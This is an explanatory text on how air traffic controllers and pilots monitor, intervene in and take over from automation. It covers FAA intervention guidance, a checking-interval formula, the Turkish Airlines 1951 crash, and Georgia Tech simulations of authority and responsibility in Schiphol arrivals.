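A spacing tool could show most of what the controller needs on one line: the aircraft it is tracking, the measured interval, the target interval, the commanded speed and the time of the next change. If the tool were tracking the wrong aircraft, it could not detect the mistake and would raise no alarm. But the controller, who had assigned a different lead aircraft, could see the error on that line before the interval began to shrink.

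## Intervening and taking over

When a controller notices that a spacing tool is tracking the wrong aircraft, the error still has to be corrected. For example, the following aircraft may still be flying at 210 knots behind a leader at 190. The controller could only question the crew, or could cancel interval management and assign every speed. The right choice depends on how much time remains before the interval becomes unsafe. That time also determines how often the controller needs to check the tool.

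### From a question to a takeover

Interventions differ in how much authority they take back. In this table, the controller takes back a little more at each step.

| Intervention | What the controller does | What the crew and its tool still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks which aircraft the crew is following | Everything |
| Warning | Tells the crew that it is closing on its leader | Everything, including how to respond |
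| Correcting one command | Tells the crew to slow to 190 knots now | Every later speed |
| Restricting the automation | Tells the crew to accept no speed above 190 knots from the tool | Any speed up to that limit |
| Switching it off | Cancels interval management | Nothing about the interval |
| Taking over | Assigns every speed until landing | How to fly the assigned speed |

The early steps cause little disruption if the controller is mistaken, because a crew that is tracking the right aircraft can answer the question in a few seconds and carry on. But the follower keeps closing on its leader while the controller waits for the answer.

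Correcting one command works faster but may leave the cause in place. If the crew slows to 190 knots while the tool is still tracking the wrong aircraft, its next command may be 210 again. The controller then has to repeat the correction every few minutes or get the crew to select the right aircraft. A limit of 190 knots lasts longer than a single correction, but it will be too high once the leader slows to 170.

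A supervisor who switches off automation before being ready to take over its work can make the situation worse. For example, once the controller cancels interval management, nobody maintains the interval until the controller starts assigning speeds.

Asking and warning work only with an agent that can respond. A pilot cannot warn an autothrottle, so the mildest intervention is to change its target speed. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods describe systems that give people even fewer options, working alone until an alarm sounds and then leaving everything to the human. A controller may know exactly what is wrong with such a system's decision but can influence it only by taking over.

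Even when milder options exist, a supervisor may not know what effect they will have. Dekker and Woods describe supervisors at a newly automated steel plant in the 1970s who could see little of what the control system was doing. They did not know how a manual correction would interact with the system's automatic compensation for a fault, so they often let faults get worse.

### When one pilot corrects another

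Airlines have turned a similar progression into a procedure. In a crew of two, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot, and the pilot monitoring checks it. An industry committee drafted intervention guidance for US airlines in the FAA's *Recommendation 15-10* (2015). The committee noted that recent reports had covered monitoring in detail but that there was less work on intervention. Much of its advice reappears in two FAA advisory circulars, *AC 120-71B* (2017) and *Flightpath Management* (2022), which recommend practices but do not bind airlines.

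The 2022 circular describes three stages. The pilot monitoring first points out the deviation, then suggests a course of action, and finally takes the controls if necessary to prevent an accident.

Suppose an aircraft is above the glidepath, the sloping path down to the runway. A cockpit instrument shows the error on a scale marked with dots, and the pilot monitoring calls "one dot high". Normally the pilot flying answers "correcting" and returns to the glidepath, which ends the intervention. If the pilot flying does not respond to two successive challenges, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around", takes the controls and climbs away for another attempt at landing.

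The rule of two challenges guards against subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot can no longer fly but shows no obvious sign of it. One unanswered call could mean that the pilot is busy or did not hear, but a second unanswered call makes that less likely. A fixed rule may also help a first officer who is reluctant to take control from a captain, because the airline has already decided when doing so is justified.

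Following the rule takes time. An aircraft on a typical approach descends at about 700 feet per minute, or nearly 12 feet per second. If the pilot monitoring allows five seconds for each of the two challenges, the aircraft descends almost 120 feet before the takeover begins. That is acceptable at 1,000 feet but not at 100. Under the guidance, each airline therefore defines which deviations require a challenge and when to take over, and training should cover how long a pilot can safely wait. The 2015 committee thought that airlines could teach communication and hand-flying but that judgment was harder to train.

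A takeover also has to leave no doubt about who is flying. The FAA recommends three steps for an ordinary exchange. One pilot says "You have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first says "You have the flight controls" again and looks to confirm the exchange. In an urgent takeover, the pilot taking control announces it.

Accident and incident analyses show that when one pilot takes over from the other, sometimes both end up flying and neither monitors. The pilot who takes over has made a decision and is ready to act on it, but the other may be startled or still trying to work out why it happened, and is unlikely to think of switching to monitoring. The FAA therefore wants crews to practise both taking control and switching to monitoring, including cases in which the first officer takes over from the captain.

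### When a pilot corrects the automation

The 2022 circular gives four examples of a pilot responding to a problem while automation is helping to fly the aircraft:

- The aircraft is gaining speed on a descent path, so the pilot deploys the speed brakes. The automation continues to follow the path.
- The vertical navigation mode is not holding the planned path. The pilot selects a simpler mode, in which the autopilot holds a vertical speed that the pilot has chosen.
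- After a route change, the pilot expects a level right turn at constant speed. The aircraft instead rolls left, adds power and pitches up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and the autothrottle and flies back to the intended path by hand.
- The aircraft sinks slightly below the glidepath and loses speed. A wind-shear warning sounds at once, and the automation switches to commands for escaping the sudden change in wind. The pilot leaves it alone.

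In the last example, the deviation is real but the automation is already dealing with it, and disconnecting it could lose valuable seconds. The FAA therefore says in its 2015 recommendation that the best intervention is sometimes to do nothing. To recognise such a case, the pilot needs to know what the system will do next as well as what the aircraft is doing now.

Pilots can separately select the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director, which displays guidance for them to follow. Because these systems can be combined in many ways, the FAA advises airlines against defining rigid levels of automation between "everything is on" and "everything is off". A pilot who disconnects one system to take over may leave another still acting on the aircraft.

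### How often the responsible agent must look

A duty to intervene also limits how long the responsible agent can look away. Pritchett (2024) proposes working backwards from how a situation develops. An analyst establishes when someone has to intervene, then subtracts the time needed for that person to get involved and for the system to stabilise. The result is the latest moment at which monitoring can still help.

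Pritchett leaves the reasoning in words. The following formula is a simplification of it and not hers:

*longest checking interval = T − (recognise + decide + take control + recover)*

Here *T* is the time between the start of the failure and the resulting harm, and each term in brackets is the time needed for one part of the response. The recovery time is how long the system takes to return to a safe state once the person has acted. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the failure begins just after a check.

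Suppose a failure takes 120 seconds to cause harm. The supervisor needs 20 seconds to recognise it, 10 to decide what to do and 15 to take control, and the system needs 30 to recover. That totals 75 seconds, so the longest safe interval between checks is 45 seconds. If the failure begins just after one check, the supervisor looks again 45 seconds later and has exactly the 75 seconds needed.

Suppose that harm follows after only 60 seconds. The response still takes 75, so the formula gives minus 15 seconds. No checking interval is short enough, because even a supervisor who never looked away would finish responding 15 seconds too late. The designer has to slow the failure, shorten the response or have a machine carry out the recovery.

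An alarm can help the operator recognize a failure sooner. If it sounded the moment the failure began and cut recognition from 20 seconds to 5, the whole response would take 60 seconds. That would be just enough, with no margin for a slow reaction. If it sounded ten seconds later, the recovery would come too late.

*T* should be based on the fastest failure the person has to catch, not an average. If one failure takes ten minutes to cause harm and another takes two, checks timed for an average of six minutes would miss the second. The response times should allow for a slow but competent supervisor on a busy day, because a design based on the average response will give many users too little time.

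The formula also assumes that every failure is visible as soon as it begins. In the spacing example, the shrinking interval could look like ordinary variation for the first minute. If a failure produces no recognisable sign for 30 seconds, those 30 seconds must also be subtracted from the checking interval, which falls from 45 seconds to 15 in the first example.

This delay can be a serious problem when an autopilot fails. According to the Federal Register (1999), the FAA had certified autopilots on the assumption that crews would notice problems through training and procedures, a dedicated failure warning, or natural cues such as a change in the aircraft's attitude or engine noise. Accidents and incidents had shown that crews could not be relied on to detect bad autopilot behaviour from natural cues alone.

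A person can also look at the evidence of a failure and miss it. The FAA cites an airline industry report in which pilots failed to notice 44 percent of a sample of errors in entering data or using automated systems. If each check has an even chance of catching a failure and the checks are independent, checking every 22.5 seconds instead of every 45 gives the supervisor two chances to catch it in time, which cuts the chance of missing it from one half to one quarter.

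### Stepping in needlessly or too late

A supervisor who checks often enough must still decide whether an odd reading justifies intervening. Waiting provides better evidence but leaves less time to act on it. The two possible mistakes are intervening when the acting agent would have managed alone and intervening too late to prevent harm.

Dekker and Woods distinguish anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is something unexpected in the process itself, such as two aircraft getting too close. An exception is a judgment that the agents in charge are not handling the anomaly well, or soon won't be. Two converging aircraft may need no help from the controller if both crews have seen the conflict and are already turning. An alarm that measures only distance can detect that the aircraft are too close, but not whether the crews are handling it.

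To see how controllers make this judgment, Dekker and Woods ran a series of studies under the rules proposed for Free Flight. The study they report in detail included four working controllers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher. The participants received invented pages from future handbooks, then worked through an incident together on a still picture of a radar display. They had no time limit, because the researchers wanted to hear as many solutions as possible.

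In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it had started to climb. Its altitude reporting had also failed. Nobody knew how high it was or whether it would land nearby or continue to its home base.

One controller wanted to put all the incoming aircraft under direct control immediately, five miles apart. The others objected that this would mean suddenly controlling a whole wave of traffic and might use twice as much space as necessary. Another idea was to leave the crews in charge but have them announce every manoeuvre in advance, which would give a busy controller too many messages to handle. Controlling only the first few aircraft would leave them mixed with others that were choosing their own paths, which one participant thought could make matters worse. Someone else suggested just warning the other crews, but the controllers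 could not say what the silent aircraft would do. They did not agree on any of these options, and one asked whether they had to do anything at all.

Dekker and Woods identify three decisions for a controller: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take from each. These decisions constrain one another. A controller who intervenes early has to include many aircraft because it is not yet clear which ones will be affected. Waiting lets the controller concentrate on a few, but each may then need detailed instructions in very little time.

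Dekker and Woods conclude that training and experience cannot remove this dilemma. Their evidence shows how the dilemma arises better than it shows how often. It comes from small groups using unfamiliar rules, and participants in the reported study faced no time pressure and worked on an unusually ambiguous case. In a clearer case, where a display shows that a tool is tracking the wrong aircraft, a controller has good grounds for acting early and only one crew to speak to.

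A good decision to intervene can look bad when the intervention turns out to have been unnecessary. Suppose a needless intervention does 1 unit of harm, in delay and extra fuel, and a late one does 99. If the chance of a real failure is *p*, the expected harm is 99 × *p* from waiting and 1 × (1 − *p*) from stepping in. These are equal when *p* is 1 percent, so the supervisor should step in whenever the chance of failure is higher than that. When it is only just higher, about 99 interventions in 100 will turn out to have been unnecessary.

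The two mistakes also have very different consequences for the person who makes them. A needless intervention has immediate consequences. An aircraft loses its place in the landing order, a crew complains and a manager asks why. The controller usually cannot prove that the intervention was needed, because the feared outcome never happened. A late intervention often has no consequences, because the acting agent recovers by itself, so on most days waiting seems the better choice. On rare occasions, however, a late intervention ends in a disaster for which a court may blame the supervisor.

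Dekker and Woods expect supervisors to alternate between intervening early and waiting. After a close call, people intervene earlier, which prevents them from learning whether the next problem would have resolved itself. They then gradually return to waiting, until something frightens them again. The evidence for this pattern comes from conversations with practitioners rather than measurements.

Unnecessary interventions do less harm when they are mild. A controller who asks a question at the first doubt gains information in a few seconds on the radio and can still take over later. In another of the studies, controllers suggested that telling aircraft which area to avoid was sufficient and easier than directing each one individually. This kind of restriction covers many aircraft at once and lets each crew choose its own way around.

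In the wind-shear example, taking over needlessly could itself cause an accident, so the loss from it is much higher than 1 unit and the pilot should demand much stronger evidence before doing so.

### Taking back the whole function

In a complete takeover, the responsible agent has to start making the decisions the automation was making, partway through a situation that may already be going wrong. Until then, that person may have been following only the results of those decisions. One controller in the Free Flight study objected to the idea of being "all of a sudden" in control of all those aircraft.

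Suppose the spacing tools in eight aircraft become unreliable and the controller has to take over the spacing. The work has four parts:

1. **Rebuilding a picture of the situation.** The controller finds out where each aircraft is, how fast it is flying and which crews are still following a speed from the tool.
2. **Regaining control.** The controller tells the crews to stop using the tool and gives the first instructions to the aircraft that are closest together.
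3. **Stabilising.** The controller slows the arrivals or spreads them further apart until no pair needs urgent attention.
4. **Diagnosing.** Only then does anyone try to find out what went wrong with the tools.

In practice the first two parts overlap. A controller who waited for a complete picture of all eight aircraft could lose separation between the first pair. At first the controller only needs to know which pair is in most danger and what instruction will help. The controller can also leave larger intervals than the tools did, which wastes runway capacity but gives everyone more time.

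Diagnosis comes last because the immediate remedy is often the same whatever the cause. The FAA expects crews to return an automated system to its previous state or disconnect it before analysing the anomaly and choosing what to do next. It adds that airline pilots should not have to act as test pilots. Crews often leave the system off for the rest of the flight so that maintenance staff can examine it on the ground.

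Acting before diagnosing a problem is harder when the remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the airspeed reading drops suddenly, the aircraft may be slowing down or the sensor may have failed. Adding power and lowering the nose would help in the first case but could make the aircraft fly too fast in the second. The pilot needs a safe interim action, such as setting a known combination of engine power and pitch, while the crew works out which reading to trust.

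### How well people take over

The experiments cover different parts of this process, and the best-known results for controllers concern the first, recognising that the automation has failed. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman found poorer detection with an inaccurate aid, but this result does not show how long the controllers then took to separate the aircraft. In the formula, poorer detection lengthens the recognition time, and a supervisor who never recognises the conflict does not reach the other steps.

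Evidence from working control centres is mostly descriptive. EATM (2004), a report from the European air traffic management programme, drew on interviews with 30 staff at three centres about how people manage system disturbances. It argued that air traffic management will always need humans because no hardware or software is totally reliable, but acknowledged that humans are fallible too.

When pilots take over from automation, they seem to struggle more with thinking than with handling the controls. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying had held up reasonably well despite little practice. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without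 a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. The study tested how pilots fly with less automation, not how they react to a sudden disconnection, so it probably understates how hard an unexpected takeover is.

The FAA's account of accidents and incidents likewise describes a pattern of manual flying errors during abnormal events that stem from deficient cognitive skills. It adds that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing, and that familiar exercises such as an approach on one engine may not reveal how they would cope with a surprise. It recommends less predictable tests, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

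Researchers have measured takeover times most often in cars. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation. Mean takeover times averaged a little under three seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing another visual task.

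Takeover times vary widely around the average of three seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers in a simulator resume control at their own pace, with no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, the fastest driver would cover 57 metres before taking control and the slowest about 770. A system that gave every driver ten seconds would allow enough time for most of them, but not for the slowest.

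Driver takeover times usually end when the driver first steers, brakes or otherwise resumes control. They leave out the time the driver needs to understand the traffic and return the car to a safe path. Someone who grabs the wheel after one second may still steer the wrong way. In the formula, these times therefore cover at most recognising, deciding and taking control, and a designer has to add the recovery time. The figures also do not transfer directly to aviation, because a driver usually has a familiar task and a clear view of the road, while a pilot may have to work out the situation from instruments.

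### Nine seconds near Schiphol

*Crashed during Approach* (Dutch Safety Board, 2010) examines the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737, in which the pilots began to take over from the automation but were too late.

The first officer was flying the approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport as part of his training on the route, and the captain was both his instructor and the pilot monitoring. A third pilot sat behind them. The left radio altimeter wrongly showed minus eight feet. The autothrottle used that reading, so it switched to the mode that reduces thrust to idle just before touchdown, although the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The autopilot used the other altimeter and kept following the glidepath.

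It is understandable that the crew missed the error at first. The aircraft had reached the glidepath from above and had to descend and slow down at the same time, so the pilots would have expected idle thrust. The display showed the wrong mode, but the aircraft's behaviour still looked right. A speed below the target would have revealed the failure, but that appeared only later.

At 1,000 feet the crew was still completing its preparations for landing. The airline's procedures required a go-around if the approach was not stable by then, but the crew continued. At about 750 feet the speed fell below the target of 144 knots. Calling out the speed and then adding thrust would probably have been enough at that point. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glidepath, and the aircraft kept slowing.

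At 460 feet the control column began to shake, warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, where the wings no longer produce enough lift. At a normal rate of descent, the aircraft would have taken about 25 seconds to descend to that height from 750 feet. A mild intervention was still possible during that time, but nobody made one.

The first officer immediately responded to the warning by pushing the control column and the throttle levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, which apparently interrupted the first officer's attempt to add thrust. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. The captain disconnected it but did not immediately add thrust. The levers went fully forward nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and, at about 350 feet, was too low to recover.

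The crew recognized the problem late and had very little time, and the takeover used up more of it. The captain had good reason to step in, as the more experienced pilot and the one accountable for the flight. But the first officer was already doing the right thing, and the change of control interrupted him at a critical moment. It also left the crew working against the autothrottle, which neither pilot had yet disconnected. If either had done so before or while pushing the levers forward, the levers would have stayed where the first officer put them.

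## Calculating the monitoring a system will need before it is built

Counting a controller's checks by hand is easy when eight aircraft each receive a new speed every two minutes. In a real stream of arrivals, nobody knows in advance how many new speeds will be needed, because when one aircraft slows down, the aircraft behind it needs a new speed, and then so does the one behind that. A designer may know that every crew will have to adjust its speed, but not how often or when.

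To estimate how much monitoring a system will need, designers usually ask experts or put pilots and controllers in a simulator. Bhattacharyya argues that experts may have little relevant experience of an operation that nobody has run before, and that simulator trials are a good final test but come so late that changing the basic division of work is expensive. A computer model without people can run as soon as the designer has listed the actions and decided who performs each one and who answers for it.

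Researchers at Georgia Tech built a program called Work Models that Compute to calculate the monitoring a system will need. Johnson's project for NASA used it to study a pilot and the automation on a flight deck. The group then extended it to air traffic control, to find mismatches between authority and responsibility and add the monitoring they require. *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations* (Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2016) describes how the program detects these requirements while it runs. *Computational Assessment of Authority and Responsibility in Air Traffic Concepts of Operation* (Pritchett, Bhattacharyya and Lewis, 2017) is the journal article on the air traffic work.

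### How the simulation works

The program keeps the work separate from the agents that do it. An action reads some values, calculates, and sets other values. For example, one action reads the aircraft's altitude and distance to the runway, and sets the commanded airspeed for the descent. Another action can then read that airspeed and enter it into the autoflight system.

Each action also has a rule for when it must next run. Updating the aircraft's movement must happen 100 times a second, calculating the spacing may need to happen every second, and starting the descent happens only once. Some actions trigger others, as when a new commanded speed triggers the action that enters it.

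The designer supplies two lists, one naming the acting agent for each action and the other naming the responsible agent. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks the action that is due soonest and moves the clock to that time.
2. It passes the action to the acting agent, which carries it out. This adds one to that agent's taskload.
3. It checks whether the responsible agent is someone else. If so, it creates a monitoring action for the responsible agent, schedules it immediately and logs it.
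4. It works out when the original action must next run and puts it back in the queue.

The run ends when it reaches a condition the designer has set, such as the last aircraft landing. Nobody monitors the monitoring actions, because the agent that performs them is also accountable for them. Otherwise, every monitoring action would require another one to check it.

The program also counts information transfers. When an action reads a value, the program looks up which action set that value. If different agents performed the two actions, it logs a transfer.

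An action is assumed to work the same way whoever performs it. This is unrealistic, but it helps with comparisons because if two runs differ only in who does what, any difference in the results comes from the division of work.

### Counting actions and checks

With one check per action, the count is simple:

*taskload = actions the agent performs + actions it answers for but another agent performs*

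An agent's taskload is the number of actions it performs or is responsible for, counting an action once even if it does both. The total for all agents is the number of actions plus the number of mismatches, where one agent performs an action and another is responsible for it.

In an invented example, an arrival lasts 15 minutes and has 66 actions: 60 speed commands, five flap settings and one clearance to descend. The ground gives the clearance, and the air (the crew and its equipment) performs the other 65 actions. To keep the arithmetic easy, the example makes the ground accountable for all 66, although real rules would make the crew accountable for the flaps.

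| Agent | Actions performed | Actions monitored | Taskload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 1 | 65 | 66 |
| Air | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Total | 66 | 65 | 131 |

If the ground performed every action itself, its taskload would also be 66. By this count, handing over 65 actions has not reduced the ground's taskload, and the total taskload has almost doubled.

That result depends on checking every action. If the ground checks only every fifth speed command but all five flap settings, it makes 12 speed checks and five flap checks, and gives one clearance. Its taskload is then 18, and the total falls to 83.

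Sixty commands in 15 minutes come 15 seconds apart, so a ground controller who checks every fifth command makes a check every 75 seconds. If the time formula from the previous section allowed at most 45 seconds between checks, the controller would have to check every third command. That makes 20 speed checks and a taskload of 26. The one-check rule would overstate the controller's work by 40 actions, and checking every fifth command would omit eight checks needed for safety.

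The count also treats every action as equal work. If the ground needs ten seconds to perform any of these actions and two seconds to check one, it would need 660 seconds to do everything itself, but only 140 seconds if it delegated 65 actions and checked them all. Delegation would therefore save 520 seconds even though the taskload is the same. But if a proper check took 15 seconds, the ground would need 985 seconds, which is more than the 900 seconds the arrival lasts.

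### Three arrivals at Schiphol

Bhattacharyya applied the method to the three arrivals at Schiphol described at the start. In the normal scenario, the aircraft from the west merges between the two from the east, and the last aircraft switches to following it. In the other scenario, the aircraft from the west asks to land first. The other two then fly longer, fanned-out paths to fall in behind it.

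The study groups related actions into blocks and divides them between ground and air in five patterns, from everything on the ground to everything in the air.

| Block of actions | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 | Pattern 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the descent, following the glidepath and landing; setting flaps and gear; steering to a waypoint | Ground | Air | Air | Air | Air |
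| Entering the commanded speed | Ground | Ground | Air | Air | Air |
| Choosing the next waypoint | Ground | Ground | Ground | Air | Air |
| Giving clearances; calculating speeds; setting the landing order | Ground | Ground | Ground | Ground | Air |

Authority and responsibility can each follow any of the same five patterns, which gives 25 combinations. Running each combination in both scenarios took 50 simulations. Two more tested a deliberately awkward division of the work, for a total of 52.

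Within a scenario, the operation itself required the same number of actions in every combination. Changing the authority pattern only moved those actions between ground and air, and only monitoring raised the total. There was no monitoring when authority and responsibility followed the same pattern. When one side performed every action and the other was responsible for all of them, there was one check for each action, which doubled the total. These results follow directly from the counting rule, so anyone who knew how many times each action ran could have worked them out without a simulation. The simulation provides those counts and shows when each action runs.

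The same number of checks can be easy or impossible to manage, depending on their timing. Sixty checks spread over 15 minutes come every 15 seconds, but if they all fall within two minutes they come every two seconds. Ijtsma and colleagues ran the 25 combinations in an earlier version of the study and showed that a controller's work can be very uneven. In one combination, the controller was busiest between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and bursts of heavy monitoring started at about 100, 180 and 480 seconds.

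The paper's text pairs authority pattern 3 with responsibility pattern 2 in this combination, but the chart's caption reverses the numbers. The text must be right, because in its version the controller is responsible for the speeds the crews enter and so has something to monitor. In the reverse combination, the controller would have nothing to monitor.

Bhattacharyya's thesis has a similar problem. Two charts show when each crew acts and monitors, but the text and captions are inconsistent about which chart shows the normal scenario and which the priority landing. The text describes monitoring bunching up for the two following aircraft whenever they have to slow down to keep their spacing. That is plausible in either scenario, but the exact times for each aircraft are uncertain. The totals do not depend on which chart is which.

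### Information transfer and coherence

In the Schiphol study, agents needed the most information transfers for their own work when ground and air shared the work fairly evenly. An agent that does all the work has set every value itself and doesn't need to ask for any. The transfers needed for monitoring instead increased with the number of mismatches, and could outnumber those needed for the work itself.

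When the ground performs every action but the crews are accountable for all of them, the crews need information from the ground for every check, because they set none of the values they must check. A designer who looked only at how the work was divided would conclude that this arrangement needs no communication, because the crews perform no actions that require information.

Bhattacharyya calls how well an agent's actions belong together coherence. In a coherent allocation, the actions given to each agent share a purpose and use the same information. In an incoherent one, agents have to take turns. For example, one agent may work out how far an aircraft should turn on a longer path while another makes the turn. The first then has to check the turn's progress and revise it, and the second has to fly the revised turn.

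The two extra simulations tested an allocation like this. The ground calculated the distance to the runway, the air started the descent, and other blocks were split similarly. Information transfer increased significantly. Some transfers have to happen in quick succession, so the arrangement would be especially sensitive to a slow or broken radio link. The simulation could not show that effect because its information transfers were instant.

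However, the awkward allocation also had a mismatch for every action, so its extra communication had two causes. Comparing it with an ordinary combination therefore exaggerates the effect of taking turns. A fairer comparison would be with the coherent combinations in which one side performs every action and the other is accountable for all of them, because those also have a mismatch for every action.

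### Whether responsibility matters more than authority

Ijtsma and colleagues calculate an agent's taskload by counting the actions it performs or is accountable for. An action counts once even if the agent both performs it and is accountable for it. Swapping the actions each agent performs with those it is accountable for therefore leaves every agent's total unchanged. This counting rule does not support their conclusion that the total demand on an agent depends more on what it is accountable for than on what it performs.

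Each of the five patterns gives the air everything the previous one did and something more, so the air's taskload depends only on the higher-numbered of the authority and responsibility patterns. For example, the air has the same taskload under authority pattern 2 with responsibility pattern 4 as under authority pattern 4 with responsibility pattern 2, although it does more monitoring in the first case and more of the work in the second.

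The claim could still be true if checking an action took more work than performing it. The next table shows one agent's load from a single action, with the work of performing it always set to 1.

| The agent's role | A check is half the work | A check is equal work | A check is twice the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs it and answers for it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Performs it only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers for it only | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
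| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When checking an action takes half as much work as performing it, taking away an agent's authority lowers its load by 0.5 if it is still responsible for the action and by 1 if it is not, an average of 0.75. Taking away its responsibility doesn't change the load if it still performs the action and lowers it by 0.5 if it does not, an average of 0.25, so authority matters more. When checking takes twice as much work as performing, the averages are 0 for authority and 1 for responsibility, so responsibility matters more. When the two take equal work, as the study assumed, both averages are 0.5.

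Designers can usually decide who performs an action, but law or policy often fixes who answers for it. In the invented arrival, the ground's taskload stays at 66 however many actions it hands over, as long as it answers for all of them and checks each one. To reduce that taskload, the designer would have to get the rules changed or show that fewer or easier checks are enough.

### Basic and complete monitoring

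The count so far measures how often the responsible agent checks, but not how much the agent looks at in each check. Bhattacharyya models two extremes. In basic monitoring, which he takes from Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, each time the acting agent performs the action, the monitor checks a single sign that the result is good. In complete monitoring, the monitor handles as many values as the acting agent does.

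Suppose a spacing calculation reads four values (the position and speed of each of two aircraft) and sets one, the new speed. For 60 calculations, basic monitoring involves 60 values and complete monitoring involves 300. If the monitor checks only every third calculation, these numbers fall to 20 and 100. The total is the number of calculations checked multiplied by the number of values checked in each.

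These extremes correspond roughly to confirmation and process monitoring. Neither model includes intervention or takeover, so a designer would have to add them as separate actions.

Basic and complete monitoring, which Bhattacharyya calls the lower and upper bounds on monitoring activity, limit only how much the monitor looks at in each check. A monitor who skips some actions does less than the lower bound, and one who adds a separate source, such as radar, may exceed the upper bound by handling more information than the acting agent.

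Each monitoring action adds one to taskload, whether the monitor glances at one number or follows the whole calculation. The difference between the two shows up only in information transfer, so a designer who compared taskloads alone would think them equally demanding.

### Working backwards from who answers

In the approach described so far, the designer proposes a division of the work and a simulation counts the consequences. Bhattacharyya also tackled the reverse problem, in which the rules fix who is accountable for each action and a computer searches for the best agent to perform it.

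He first represented the work as a network. Each action is a point, weighted by the number of times it runs. A line joins two actions when one reads a value that the other has set, and its weight is the number of times this happens. All the weights come from a single run of the simulation. Suppose the spacing calculation passes 60 speeds to the action that enters them. Assigning the two actions to different agents then requires 60 transfers between agents, while assigning both to the same agent requires none.

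The computer then divides the network between ground and air. Whenever it gives an action to the side that is not accountable for it, the network gains a monitoring action and the information needed to perform it. The Schiphol network had 25 actions, counting each aircraft's copies separately, so there are about 33.6 million ways to divide them between ground and air.

A genetic algorithm searched these possibilities. Such an algorithm starts with a set of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, and combines and randomly alters them to produce new candidates. It often finds good solutions quickly but is not guaranteed to find the best one.

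Bhattacharyya gave it two opposite goals, minimising and maximising the information that passes between ground and air. Passing less information makes the operation less vulnerable to hacking or a failed link, while passing more means that more than one agent knows what is happening and can catch an error. He combined each goal with the five responsibility patterns and six rules about taskload, making 60 cases. One rule set no limits, three required ground and air to have equal performed work, equal monitoring or equal total work, and two capped the ground's performed work or its monitoring.

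When there were no limits and one side was accountable for all the work, the algorithm minimised information transfer by giving that side all the work, so nothing had to pass between the two. It maximised transfer by giving all the work to the other side, so that every transfer was for monitoring. Averaged over the 30 cases for each goal, maximising produced nearly three times as much information transfer as minimising.

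Minimising communication does not always remove mismatches between who performs an action and who answers for it. In responsibility patterns 2 and 3, the crews answer for some of the actions, including steering to a waypoint. With no limits on taskload, the algorithm still gave all the work to the ground, so the crews had to monitor some of the ground's actions. Sharing the work would have required the crews and the ground to exchange even more information.

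Under the taskload rules, requiring equal totals for ground and air can increase the combined taskload. If the ground is accountable for all 66 actions in the invented arrival, its taskload is 66 no matter who performs them. The air can match that only by performing all 66, which brings the combined total to 132, the highest possible. The algorithm chose this kind of division when its goal was to maximise information transfer.

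Capping the work that the ground performs can be equally misleading. Bhattacharyya set this cap at 850 actions, midway between half of the actions and all of them, which implies a total of about 1,130. When the ground was accountable for every action, the cap moved some actions to the air, but the ground then had to monitor them. With one check per action, the ground's total taskload did not fall.

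Some of the solutions would be awkward for people to use. In one, the ground calculates the distance to the runway for some aircraft and the crew does it for others. (The text and the table of results differ on which aircraft are in which group.) The algorithm splits the job this way because the calculation runs more often for an aircraft that is adjusting its spacing throughout the approach. But a controller would have to remember which crews were doing their own calculation. The algorithm's goal does not penalise allocations that are hard to remember, so a designer should treat its solutions as suggestions.

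### The same count inside a cockpit

The Schiphol study treats a crew and its equipment as one agent, so it leaves out the crew's monitoring of its own autopilot. Johnson's earlier study covers that monitoring by modeling a pilot and the automation flying a Boeing 747-400 from cruise at 31,000 feet to just before landing in Los Angeles.

The study compares four arrangements. In the highly automated one, the data-link design described earlier, controllers' instructions go straight into the flight management system. In the mostly automated one, the pilot receives the instructions and programs them into the system. In the mixed one, the pilot selects altitudes and speeds on a panel while the system steers. In the mostly manual one, the pilot also selects the heading.

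Johnson tested each arrangement on a normal arrival and on three kinds of disturbance: a late clearance to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. Johnson also varied how thoroughly the pilot monitored and how many actions the pilot could have in progress at once (3, 7 or 50). With three versions of each disturbance, the design had 360 runs.

The table shows three of the results. The third column gives Johnson's measure of coherence, the number of functions that belong entirely to one agent. The last column gives the average number of pilot actions per flight when the limit was 50, which was too high to have any effect.

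| Arrangement | Mismatched functions | Functions belonging to one agent | Pilot actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 14 of 21 | 543 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 15 of 21 | 544 |
| Mixed | 1 | 14 of 21 | 902 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 16 of 21 | 773 |

The number of mismatches is a poor guide to the pilot's total work. The mixed arrangement had only one mismatch but gave the pilot the most to do, working the panel for altitude and speed and also monitoring the automatic steering. In the two most automated arrangements, most of the pilot's actions were monitoring.

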